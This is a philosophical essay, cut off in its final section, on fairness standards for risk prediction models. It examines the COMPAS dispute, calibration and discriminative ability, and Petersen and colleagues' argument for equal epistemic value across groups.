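# Equal epistemic value across groups as a fairness standard for risk prediction models

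## Risk scores and the dispute over what makes them fair

A risk prediction model is a statistical tool that uses facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure or number of past arrests, to estimate the probability of some event for that person. Doctors use such models to help decide whom to treat, courts to help decide whom to release before trial, and banks to help decide who gets a loan. Groups defined by race, sex, age, income and other traits differ in health, arrest records and much else, and since about 2016 philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued over what makes a model fair to all of them. Much of that argument depends on distinguishing the score a model produces from the decision somebody makes based on it.

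### From a score to a decision

A risk score, R, is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a person will have an outcome. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A person with Y = 1 is called a "positive", even if the event is harmful, such as a heart attack, and a person with Y = 0 is called a "negative". Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of CRASH, a model for patients with traumatic brain injury, which puts a hypothetical 54-year-old's risk of death or severe disability within six months at 0.59. The patient will either have that outcome or not, and nobody knows which, so the score has to be read as a statement about a group of similar people. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor explaining a five-year risk of death of 0.3 might tell the patient that,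 among 100 people with the same characteristics, the model leads one to expect 30 deaths and 70 survivors.

A score is meant to approximate the true risk, P(Y=1 | X), which is the probability of the outcome given X, the information the model receives. A person has no single true risk. As Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, each person belongs to indefinitely many subgroups, and a different choice of predictors puts them in a different subgroup, with a different risk. For example, a woman with an ovarian tumour has one true risk of cancer given her age alone and another given her age and an ultrasound scan.

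Scores can also be far from the true risk. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, starting from six predictors and varying factors such as the modelling method, the definition of tumour size, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients. They ran all the models on the same 100 women. Overall, the models were good at ranking malignant tumours above benign ones. But even when each model was trained on 10,000 patients, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single woman spanned 0.39 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

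A score becomes a decision once somebody chooses a threshold, the score above which a person is selected, treated or classed as high risk. For example, NICE, the British institute that issues clinical guidelines, tells doctors to calculate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with a tool called QRISK3 and to offer a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) to people whose score is 10% or more. Patients at 9% and 11% have nearly the same risk but fall on different sides of the threshold, while patients at 11% and 40% fall on the same side. NICE softens the rule by telling doctors not to rule out a statin below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for it.

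American doctors use lower treatment thresholds. According to Khan and Eaton's summary, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a 2026 American guideline recommends cholesterol-lowering drugs from a ten-year risk of 5% and considers them reasonable from 3%, after a discussion with the patient. The guideline uses a different tool, PREVENT, whose outcome covers heart attacks and strokes, so the percentages are not strictly comparable with the British ones. Even so, choosing a threshold is a judgement about benefits, harms and costs, and changing it would not alter anybody's score.

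The best-known example from criminal justice is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from the American company Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS uses a questionnaire and criminal records to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The questionnaire has no question about race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". A score is not itself a probability, so interpreting a 7 requires checking how often people who scored 7 went on to reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that judges and other officials use such scores at every stage of the criminal justice process, starting with setting bond amounts.

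### Two kinds of error

In a hypothetical example, a model has scored 100 people, an official has set a threshold that puts 50 of them in the high-risk class, and the outcomes are known.

| | Outcome happened (Y=1) | Outcome did not happen (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as high risk | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Classed as low risk | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, which is 40 of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives whom the official classed as positive, which is 20 of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of positives whom the official classed as negative, which is 10 of 40, or 25%. The last two are the error rates, and each is calculated from a single column of the table.

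Reading along a row shows how often a label was right. Of the 50 people in the high-risk class, 30 had the outcome, so a high-risk label was right 60% of the time. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value. The other 40% of the row were false alarms. The false positive rate is usually defined as the number of false alarms divided by the number of people who turned out not to have the outcome, and this definition is the one needed to understand the COMPAS dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by everyone predicted to have the trait, which would make the rate 40% here.

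Error rates also change with the threshold, even when everyone's score stays the same. If the official raises the threshold until only 20 people remain in the high-risk class, 16 of whom have the outcome, the false positive rate falls to 4 in 60, or 7%, and the false negative rate rises to 24 in 40, or 60%.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida, where officials use the tool mainly to decide on pretrial release, and had matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses a new arrest within two years as the outcome, which is not quite the same as a new crime. To count errors, the reporters set the threshold between "low" and "medium" because, according to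 Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.

Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a medium or high score, so the false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Among those with a new arrest, 461 of 966 white defendants had a low score, compared with 532 of 1,901 Black defendants. On these figures, COMPAS's errors tended to be too severe for Black defendants and too lenient for white defendants.

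Northpointe replied that ProPublica had picked the wrong measure. The company pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, and that the tool had roughly the same overall error rate in both groups. ProPublica had conceded the second point, and its counts roughly support it, since the classification was wrong for 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white ones.

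Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016. They took ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and ran the tests that psychologists and education researchers use to look for bias in examinations. They first tested discriminative ability, which is how well scores separate people who have the outcome from people who do not. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random person with the outcome gets a higher score than a random person without it, counting ties as half, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. They also tested whether a given score went with the same rate of new arrests in both groups, and concluded that it roughly did.

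| | Black defendants | White defendants | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | ProPublica |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | ProPublica |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% | ProPublica |
| New arrest, among those with a low score | 35% | 29% | Flores and colleagues |
| New arrest, among those with a medium score | 56% | 53% | Flores and colleagues |
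| New arrest, among those with a high score | 75% | 73% | Flores and colleagues |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.69 | Flores and colleagues |

The scores match arrests only roughly, since Black defendants had somewhat more new arrests in all three categories. This match is also a looser property than calibration within groups, which the literature usually discusses. Calibration within groups holds when, in each group, a share r of the people given score r have the outcome. For example, 30% of the Black defendants with a score of 0.3 would have the outcome, as would 30% of the white defendants with that score. Scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so they cannot satisfy this definition as they stand. At most, each score can correspond to the same arrest rate in every group, whatever that rate is.

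Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied the two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the two-year sample. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But the correction changes the share of people with a given classification who reoffend, and because Flores and colleagues used ProPublica's files, their arrest rates are probably too high as well.

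Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the reoffending scales on people awaiting trial, which is how Broward County was using them, although Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole. They accused the reporters of forcing a yes-or-no prediction on a tool that offered only probabilities in three bands. Yet when they redid the error count, the gap remained. With the cutoff between low and medium, they found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white ones, and with the cutoff between medium and high, 14% and 5%. The complaint about yes-or-no predictions therefore leaves the unequal error rates in place and amounts to denying that such rates are a fact about the score.

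### Two objects of judgement

ProPublica and its critics agreed on nearly all the important numbers but disagreed about which ones bear on fairness. ProPublica had itself published the 63% and 59% figures that support the tool, and its critics had reproduced the error rates that count against it. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, says the two sides started from different places. Northpointe started from the score and asked what then happened to the people who had it, while ProPublica started from what happened and asked how the tool had classed, for example, everyone who stayed free of arrest.

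The two procedures evaluate different things. ProPublica's error rates describe a classification, which exists only after someone has chosen a cutoff score. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues were mostly concerned with the score's value as evidence. According to Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the idea behind calibration is that a given score should have the same evidential value whichever group the person belongs to. Hellman argues that whether a score means the same thing for both groups matters to what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas the error rates matter to what the judge should do, and Hellman thinks it a mistake to treat the two measures as competing conceptions of the same thing.

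The division is not exact. The 63% and 59% depend on ProPublica's threshold just as the error rates do, and some measures related to the error rates need no threshold, such as the average score among people who did not reoffend, which Hedden lists among the proposed criteria for scores. But the clash between the two kinds of measure set off the modern literature on algorithmic fairness, especially after computer scientists proved that equality on both is usually impossible when base rates differ. Many writers have since described this as a trade-off between two kinds of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that they are assuming both measures capture something important.

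Hedden also insists on separating predictions from decisions. People can use a fair prediction unfairly, and a single model may serve several purposes or only satisfy curiosity. A doctor may want a score only to tell a patient their risk, without using a threshold to classify them. There are then no classification errors to count, but the score may still serve some groups of patients better than others, which leaves the question of what makes the score itself fair.

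In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), Petersen, Ganz and colleagues argued that a risk model is fair when it has similar epistemic value for every group, meaning that it is about equally useful for predicting people's true risks in each group. They took this to require similar calibration and discriminative ability across groups.

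## The argument for equal epistemic value

Petersen and colleagues, who work at two Danish universities and a Copenhagen hospital, presented their paper in Chicago in June 2023, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Their central argument takes up only a few sentences of it. With the implicit steps written out, it goes like this:

1. A risk model aims to approximate people's true risks.
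2. It is worth judging a model's fairness apart from any decision that somebody makes with its scores.
3. Apart from decisions, a model's fairness can depend only on how well the model achieves its aim in different groups, which is its epistemic value for each group.
4. A model is fair if it has similar epistemic value for every group.
5. Epistemic value consists of calibration and discriminative ability.
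6. So a model is fair if its calibration is similar in every group and its discriminative ability is too.

The conclusion sets no minimum level of epistemic value. A model that overestimates everyone's risk by ten percentage points is badly calibrated, but it meets the calibration requirement because it is equally bad for all groups. A model that overestimates one group's risks by ten points and underestimates another's by the same amount also meets the requirement, taken literally, because the errors are the same size. Petersen and colleagues mention a statistic that would show the direction of the error, but only as an optional further measure.

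They are also not quite consistent about how much their conclusion establishes. In the abstract, they call equal epistemic value "a key desideratum", which suggests that it is one desirable property among several. In the body, they simply call a model fair if it has this property. Near the end, they write that an analysis like theirs "can play just a small part" in deciding whether to use a model. This remark is compatible with the definition, since a fair model may still be a bad one to use.

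The published abstract makes this limit clearer than the preprint's abstract by adding that even fair risk scores can lead to unfair rankings. The two abstracts are otherwise nearly identical, and the preprint's text already contained that result, so the addition is a change of emphasis. The result means that a hospital could use a score that meets both requirements to decide who gets a scarce treatment and still treat some group unfairly.

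### Where the idea of epistemic value comes from

"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge. People scored probability estimates long before Petersen and colleagues wrote, a practice that owes much to weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist George Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the forecast probability R and the outcome Y, (R − Y)², where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.3 gets a penalty of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry.

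The reason for squaring the difference appears when one works out the average penalty. If the true probability is p and the forecaster gives r, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when r equals p. The forecaster therefore does best, on average, by giving the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. When p is 0.3, for example, a forecast of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.30. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between forecast and outcome, which averages 0.42 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0. The forecaster would then do best to forecast no chance of rain. A proper rule rewards closeness to the true risk, even though only outcomes are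 observed.

Philosophers later used the same rules to assess beliefs. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argued that people should aim for high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods, with credit for being close. Suppose somebody is 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it will not. The Brier penalty, averaged over the two beliefs, is 0.10 if it rains and 0.50 if it does not. Confidences of 70% and 30% would get 0.09 and 0.49, so they are closer to the truth whether or not it rains. Joyce proved that anyone whose confidences break the laws of probability could be more accurate in every possible situation by obeying them. The older argument for obeying them was that anyone who did not would lose money on bets, but Joyce wanted a reason that did not depend on how people act on their beliefs.

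This field is now called epistemic utility theory. Richard Pettigrew surveys it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), and Petersen and colleagues cite an earlier edition of that entry. The theory assigns a "purely epistemic value" to a state of belief, given how the world turns out, much as ordinary decision theory assigns a value to the result of an action, such as getting wet without an umbrella. Philosophers in the field now most commonly assume strictly proper scoring rules as their measures of this value, according to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. Pettigrew came closest to risk prediction in *Accuracy, Chance, and the Principal Principle* (2012), which adapts Joyce's argument to defend David Lewis's principle that a person's confidence in an event should match what they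 know of its objective chance.

There is respectable precedent for valuing a probability estimate without asking how anyone will use it. That precedent gives less support to splitting epistemic value into calibration and discriminative ability. Petersen and colleagues write that many strands of research converge on calibration as a key desirable property, but Joyce denied that calibration is a reasonable measure of accuracy. Pettigrew's *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* sets out the standard argument from accuracy, which starts from the claim that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value for a degree of confidence. On that view, accuracy is the one quantity to compare between groups.

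### Why calibration is not enough

Petersen and colleagues agree that a calibrated score can be nearly worthless. Their example is a model that gives each person the base rate of their group. If two groups of 100 people have base rates of 10% and 40%, everyone in the first gets a score of 0.1 and everyone in the second gets 0.4. These scores are perfectly calibrated within both groups, but they don't help a doctor decide which members of the higher-risk group most need attention, because the 40 who will fall ill have the same score as the 60 who will not. The AUROC is 0.5 in each group, the same as guessing.

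The score has some value because it gives the average risk in each group. Across all 200 people it has a respectable AUROC of 0.70, but only because most of the people who fall ill belong to the group with the higher score. The model's failure to separate people is visible only when one measures discriminative ability within each group.

A model can also separate people perfectly while its scores are badly wrong as probabilities. This happens if it gives slightly more than 0.5 to everyone who will have the outcome and slightly less than 0.5 to everyone else. Petersen and colleagues call this model "maximally miscalibrated", which is an overstatement. Scores of 0.99 for people who will have the outcome and 0.98 for everyone else would separate them equally well and, if most people will not have the outcome, would be further off on average.

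They conclude that the two properties are independent and need separate measures. They therefore reject the Brier score as a pure measure of either, because it combines the two. The score also varies with the base rate. In the two-group example, the average Brier penalty is 0.09 in the group with the lower base rate and 0.24 in the other, although in both groups the model predicts only the group's average risk for each person.

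Keeping the two measures separate makes the fairness standard stricter. If they were combined into a single quantity, a group with poor calibration could still match another group's total through better discriminative ability. Petersen and colleagues require both measures to be similar across groups, but they do not say why it would be unfair to let one offset the other. One possible reason is that the two faults have different remedies. A developer can often correct calibration by rescaling the scores, which leaves their ranking and therefore the AUROC unchanged, whereas improving discriminative ability usually takes better information. Both requirements can be met even when base rates differ. Petersen and colleagues construct an example in which the base rates are two thirds and one third, every score equals the true risk, and the AUROC is the same in both groups.

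The demand for similar discriminative ability departs further from the aim of risk modelling. Imagine that a model's only inputs are a person's group and the result of a blood test, and that half of each group tests positive. In group A, 90% of people with a positive test have the disease, as do 10% of those with a negative test. In group B, the figures are 60% and 40%. A model that uses these percentages as its scores gives every person their true risk, because true risk is relative to the information the model receives. No model with the same inputs could approximate true risk better for either group. Yet the AUROC is 0.90 in group A and 0.60 in group B, so the model counts as unfair under this demand.

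The base-rate score raises the same difficulty. If a model receives only a person's group, then the base rate is that person's true risk, and a model that reports it fully meets step 1. Getting from the aim to discriminative ability requires the further premise that a model is more valuable to a group when its inputs are more informative about who will have the outcome. This premise is plausible, since a patient in group B would have good reason to want a better test, but it concerns the information that developers collect as well as how the model uses it.

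### Why judge a score apart from decisions

Petersen and colleagues set decisions aside for several reasons. Developers may not know which threshold people will use, and users may change it later. For example, British and American guidelines recommend cholesterol-lowering drugs at different levels of estimated risk. Developers may also not know how harmful each kind of error will be, and any fairness measure based on classifications depends on assumptions about those harms.

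Separating the score from the decision also makes it easier to find the source of a problem. If a hospital gives too little treatment to one group, the scores may be too low for that group, or the hospital may have set a threshold that serves the group badly. These two problems have different remedies. In some cases there is no decision rule to examine, because a judge or doctor considers the score along with other information before deciding.

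Petersen and colleagues also argue that risk scores help people to oversee an automated system in a meaningful way, because a score of 0.6 conveys an uncertainty that the label "high risk" conceals. They cite the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes interpreting the output correctly and being able to override it. The article does not require the output to be a probability, so a provider can comply without offering risk scores.

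Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, had already objected that earlier work on the unequal effects of scores did not account for the variety of ways people use them. They proposed comparing how well a score ranks positives from one group above negatives from another. Petersen and colleagues add a reason for choosing between such measures, namely the aim of predicting true risks.

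If the threshold is unknown or likely to change, one can test a range of thresholds, as Petersen and colleagues themselves recommend, and one can treat unknown costs in the same way. Neither problem shows that fairness is independent of decisions. The case for judging the scores separately is stronger in the situations Hedden had in mind, where nobody uses the scores to classify anyone or where one model serves several purposes. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) points out that a tool free of predictive bias may still affect groups unequally, depending on how and where people use it. If the effects vary while the scores stay the same, it makes sense to assess the scores separately from each use.

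Predictive performance may not be the only thing left to judge once decisions are set aside. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) also distinguishes making a prediction from acting on it. Jorgensen suggests that predicting someone's behaviour from statistics about similar people may not be disrespectful, but that harming the person on that basis alone is disrespectful, because a little more information could easily change the estimate.

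Yet Jorgensen also objects to some predictors in criminal justice, arguing that people should be able to know which facts about them count as predictors and deliberately avoid them. This requirement rules out relying on unchosen properties such as socioeconomic status. A model that relies on them violates the requirement even if it predicts equally well for every group, and one can check its inputs for them without knowing any threshold.

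Petersen and colleagues could answer that Jorgensen's complaint is about imposing burdens on people because of such predictors, and therefore about decisions. That would save step 3, but it would require counting every objection to a model's inputs as an objection to its use. They also say that their analysis ignores interpretability and procedural fairness, which is in tension with the claim that a model's fairness, apart from decisions, can only be a matter of performance.

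### Value judgements in the model itself

Petersen and colleagues also face a challenge to their distinction between building a risk model, which they describe as a purely statistical task, and making decisions, which they say depends on how desirable people find different outcomes. Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that value judgements enter well before anyone uses the scores to make a decision.

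Biddle draws on work about inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should require stronger evidence that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A risk score seems to avoid this problem, because a model that outputs 0.3 does not accept or reject a hypothesis, and whoever uses the score has to weigh the possible errors.

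To build a risk prediction model, developers have to choose an outcome, collect data and accept some level and kind of error. "Reoffending" might mean a new arrest or a new conviction, and the choice changes who counts as having reoffended. In one of Petersen and colleagues' case studies, the outcome is a medical practitioner's diagnosis of depression, so a depressed person who never sees a doctor is counted as not depressed. Biddle argues that design choices in such systems involve trade-offs that reflect values, and that some of them affect groups differently. He applies this argument to State v. Loomis, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing.

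The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that designing a program involves value-laden choices. Johnson therefore criticises the fallback position that values affect the data and the final decisions but everything in between is neutral inference. A simple example would be the choice to minimise the average error over everyone in the data, which gives a large group more influence on the model than a small one. A developer could instead give the groups equal weight, and statistics alone does not determine which choice is right.

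Petersen and colleagues can accept most of this. They cite Biddle and concede that risk models can "never be fully neutral or objective", because somebody always chooses what to measure, what to call a crime or a disease, and whom to include. This makes their description of modelling as purely statistical too strong, but their argument does not depend on it. Once somebody has fixed the outcome and the data, how well the scores predict that outcome in each group is a factual matter, and the answer does not change when a court or hospital moves its threshold. That is enough to judge the scores apart from the decisions. Whether the developers chose the right outcome is a separate question, and treating it as one fits well with the aim of finding out where unfairness comes from.

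I think this reply works against the general claim that models are full of value judgements.

The argument works less well for the details of measurement. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, and Petersen and colleagues accept that a measure restricted to a smaller range is more appropriate when only that range matters. A clinic that offers treatment at a risk of about 10% has little use for knowing how well a model ranks people between 60% and 90%. Choosing a good measure of discriminative ability therefore requires some knowledge of the decisions that the argument set aside.

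Deciding whether an AUROC of 0.70 in one group is similar to 0.74 in another also requires a value judgment. Petersen and colleagues leave it to experts in the relevant field to decide how large a difference is a problem and how certain one has to be that it exists. They recommend giving those experts the results for each group with confidence intervals. This is sensible, but it raises Rudner's problem again, because how large a gap an expert should tolerate depends on what people will do with the scores. Biased data are a more serious limit. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a model may predict arrests equally well in both groups but predict crime much less well in one of them. Petersen and colleagues admit that their measures can miss any amount of unfairness when the data are biased in this way.

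### The assumption of equality

The argument depends mainly on two claims. The first is that a score's fairness, considered apart from decisions, depends only on its predictive performance. The second is that this performance should be similar across groups. Petersen and colleagues give a short argument for the first, based on the aim of risk modelling, but none for the second. In their introduction they promise "a principled argument for equality of epistemic value", but their argument only supports using epistemic value to compare groups. They add the requirement of equality when they define a fair model.

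Fairness involves comparing how different groups fare, but it need not require them to fare equally, although the comparison may have made equality seem to follow. One alternative standard would require a model to perform adequately for every group. Another would require it to perform as well for each group as the available information allows. The blood-test model meets this second standard, despite an AUROC of 0.90 in one group and 0.60 in the other. Writers on "predictive justice" have discussed whether the patients in group B have a complaint about fairness or only a reason to want a better test, but Petersen and colleagues assume an answer without arguing for it.

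## Calibration within groups

Petersen and colleagues' first requirement is that a model be about equally well calibrated for every group. Writers on fairness use "calibration" for several properties, and an argument for one does not always support the others.

### Definitions

A model is calibrated overall if, for every score r, a share r of the people with that score have the outcome:

P(Y=1 | R=r) = r.

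Calibration within groups requires the same match inside each group g:

P(Y=1 | R=r, G=g) = r, for every r and every g.

A model can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about each group. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2021) imagine 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8, of whom 80 reoffend, as the score predicts. Suppose 81 of the 100 are men, and all but one of the men reoffend. The score is then much too low for the men, 99% of whom reoffend, and much too high for the 19 women, none of whom do.

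A weaker condition requires only that people with the same score face the same risk, whatever their group:

P(Y=1 | R=r, G=a) = P(Y=1 | R=r, G=b).

Loi and Heitz call this condition "between-group calibration", but "equal risk at equal scores" is harder to confuse with the other definitions. It does not require accurate scores. If half the people with a score of 0.8 in every group have the outcome, the condition holds even though the score overstates their risk by 30 percentage points. Hedden suggests in a footnote that fairness may require only equal risk at equal scores, and that calibration within groups also requires accuracy.

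### Similar degrees of miscalibration

Petersen and colleagues ask for similar degrees of miscalibration across groups, rather than requiring either of these properties exactly. No real model is perfectly calibrated, so every model would fail a standard of exact calibration. In their study of depression risk, which used registry data on more than 400,000 people, the model was very well calibrated overall but clearly better calibrated for some groups than for others.

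Comparing how well calibrated the scores are across groups requires a single number for each group. The measure squares the gap between score and outcome rate at each score level, averages the squares and takes the square root. Squaring removes the sign, so the number shows how far off the scores are but not whether they are too high or too low. This number is also hard to estimate for small groups.

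Neither this requirement nor equal risk at equal scores guarantees the other. If scores are ten percentage points too high for group A and ten too low for group B, the requirement holds because the average error is the same in both groups, but a score of 0.3 corresponds to a risk of 20% in A and 40% in B. Equal scores do carry equal risks if a score of 0.2 is correct in both groups and a score of 0.8, the only other score, corresponds to a risk of 60% in both. But if 80% of A and 20% of B have the higher score, the average error is 0.16 in A and 0.04 in B, four times as large for A.

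*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the gap between the groups directly, as the difference in their outcome rates at a given score. This measure also treats miscalibration as a matter of degree, but it keeps the sign of the errors. The gap is zero if the model overestimates both groups equally, and 20 points if it overestimates one by 10 points and underestimates the other by 10. The paper also adds the gaps at all scores into one weighted sum. In that sum, a gap that favours one group at low scores can cancel a gap that favours the other at high scores.

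### The same score as the same evidence

The usual argument for calibration is about what people can learn from a score. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write that calibration makes risk scores "mean the same thing for all protected groups". Hedden puts the point in terms of evidence. If a score of 0.7 went with a risk of 70% for men and 50% for women, nobody could tell what to believe about a person from the score without also knowing the person's sex. Hedden thinks that such a model seems to treat people differently because of their group.

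Long describes the harm that miscalibration can cause. Suppose that judges detain everyone with a score of 8 or more, believing that an 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest, when it means only 60% for Black defendants. Among defendants with an 8, the chance of being detained needlessly is then 20% for white defendants and 40% for Black defendants. Long compares this to a court that has calibrated scores but openly detains Black defendants from a score of 6 and white defendants from a score of 8, which hardly anyone would defend. This objection to miscalibration does not depend on base rates, since a model can overestimate the risks of a group with any base rate.

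Long argues that calibration is necessary only once the thresholds are right. If detention does more harm to the members of one group, different thresholds may be justified, and a miscalibrated score could produce them by accident. Long adds that calibration is not sufficient, because a calibrated procedure can be needlessly inaccurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a lender who scores everyone at their group's average risk and so denies loans to some creditworthy applicants.

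Hellman concludes that equal accuracy is a poor measure of fairness, because it bears on belief and fairness usually concerns action. Long's example is a partial answer, since the judges' false belief about what a score of 8 means leads directly to harsher treatment. Another answer, from Hedden, is that some beliefs may wrong people by themselves. For example, a guest at a club who assumes from base rates that a Black man there works for the club seems to do something objectionable, even if the guest never acts on the assumption.

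The harm in Long's example depends on the judges not knowing the figures. A judge who knew them could read a Black defendant's 8 as 60%, and the two groups would again face the same standard. But the judge would have to take race into account, and in *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) considered it highly undesirable for a tool to create an incentive to do so.

None of this quite supports the standard that Petersen and colleagues propose. The argument from evidence supports requiring that people with the same score have the same risk, whatever their group. Both this requirement and their standard allow a score that is wrong by the same amount and in the same direction for everybody. But their standard also allows errors that are equal in size and opposite in direction between groups, which the requirement rules out. To rely on this argument, they would have to compare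 the direction of the errors as well as their size.

### Films and parole

Loi and Heitz argue that unequal calibration is unfair in some uses of a score but not in others. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination. Under the definition they adopt, this roughly means treating someone worse because they belong to a socially important group, when the motive is hostility or when many such acts would leave the group worse off. Without hostility, the fairness of each use depends on whether miscalibration makes one group worse off.

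In the first case, Ann and Bob use a service that gives each film a score, which both of them read as the probability that they will enjoy it. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the true probability is p, watching is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. Ann's scores are calibrated. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her average value per film is the integral of 2p − 1 from 0.5 to 1, which is 0.25, the most that any rule would give her.

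Bob's scores are not calibrated, and he does not know it. Suppose each score is p², where p is the true probability that he will enjoy the film. A film he has a 60% chance of enjoying gets a score of 0.36, so he skips it. He watches only films that score above 0.5, which means p is above 0.71, and his average payoff falls to 0.207. If the service treats all women like Ann and all men like Bob, men lose about a sixth of the benefit, and Loi and Heitz count this as discrimination against them.

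Distorted scores would not harm Bob if they all stayed on the correct side of 0.5, because he would make the same choices as before. Loi and Heitz reply that men have different alternatives to watching a film. A man with a book worth 0.5 to him should watch a film only if p is above 0.75, so a distortion that is harmless to one man will harm another.

The case can also test the requirement of similar degrees. Suppose Ann's scores are now too high by as much as Bob's are too low, so that a film with true probability p gets 2p − p² from her service and p² from his. She watches whenever p is above 0.29, and her average payoff is 0.207, the same as his. Equal risk at equal scores fails badly here, since a score of 0.49 means a 29% chance for her and a 70% chance for him. Yet neither is worse off, so the requirement that Petersen and colleagues propose gives the right result.

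That result depends on the threshold. If both also have the good book, Bob watches films scored above 0.87 and does better by 0.049 on average than he would by always reading. Ann watches every film scored above 0.5, but her good and bad choices cancel out, so she does no better on average than she would by always reading. Whether errors of the same size in opposite directions do equal harm depends on how people use the scores, and Petersen and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on that information.

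Loi and Heitz also claim that men could lose more than women even if the error rates were equal. In their example, men and women watch equally many films that they should have skipped, but each film has about a 10% chance of pleasing the men who watch it and about a 40% chance for the women, so the men lose more. However, the example counts a film as a "false positive" if its chance of pleasing the viewer was too low to justify watching it, whereas the usual false positive rate counts films that people watched and disliked. With the usual definition, two groups with the same error rates and the same base rate would have the same average payoff in this example.

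In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge decides on parole using a label, "high risk" or "low risk". The label is based on a calibrated score, with different thresholds for men and women that give both sexes the same false positive and false negative rates. Because men and women reoffend at different rates, the label cannot then indicate the same risk for both. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who stays in prison but would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. They conclude that the label's unequal meaning leaves neither sex worse off and is not unfair.

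Equal false positive rates equalize the harm of needless imprisonment only among people who would not have reoffended. Suppose that the false positive rate is 10% for both sexes and that 40% of the men and 20% of the women would reoffend. Then 6 of every 100 men and 8 of every 100 women would be imprisoned needlessly. Comparing only people who would not have reoffended may be right, but ProPublica made the same comparison, and its critics would not accept it without an argument.

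Loi and Heitz examine the label rather than the score because the label affects the prisoners. They are right to do so if the question is about the judge's decisions, but the score behind the label is calibrated within both groups. They also mention a variant with a single threshold and a distorted score, which would have the same effect on prisoners. The judge could produce that effect with undistorted scores and two thresholds, so the case gives no reason to prefer the distorted score.

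### A hiring committee

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen tests calibration on a case with no computer, in which a committee assesses 500 men and 500 women for a job. Past sexism has kept women from getting the experience they need, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

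| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified by the committee | 194 | 66 |
| Qualified, among those judged qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |

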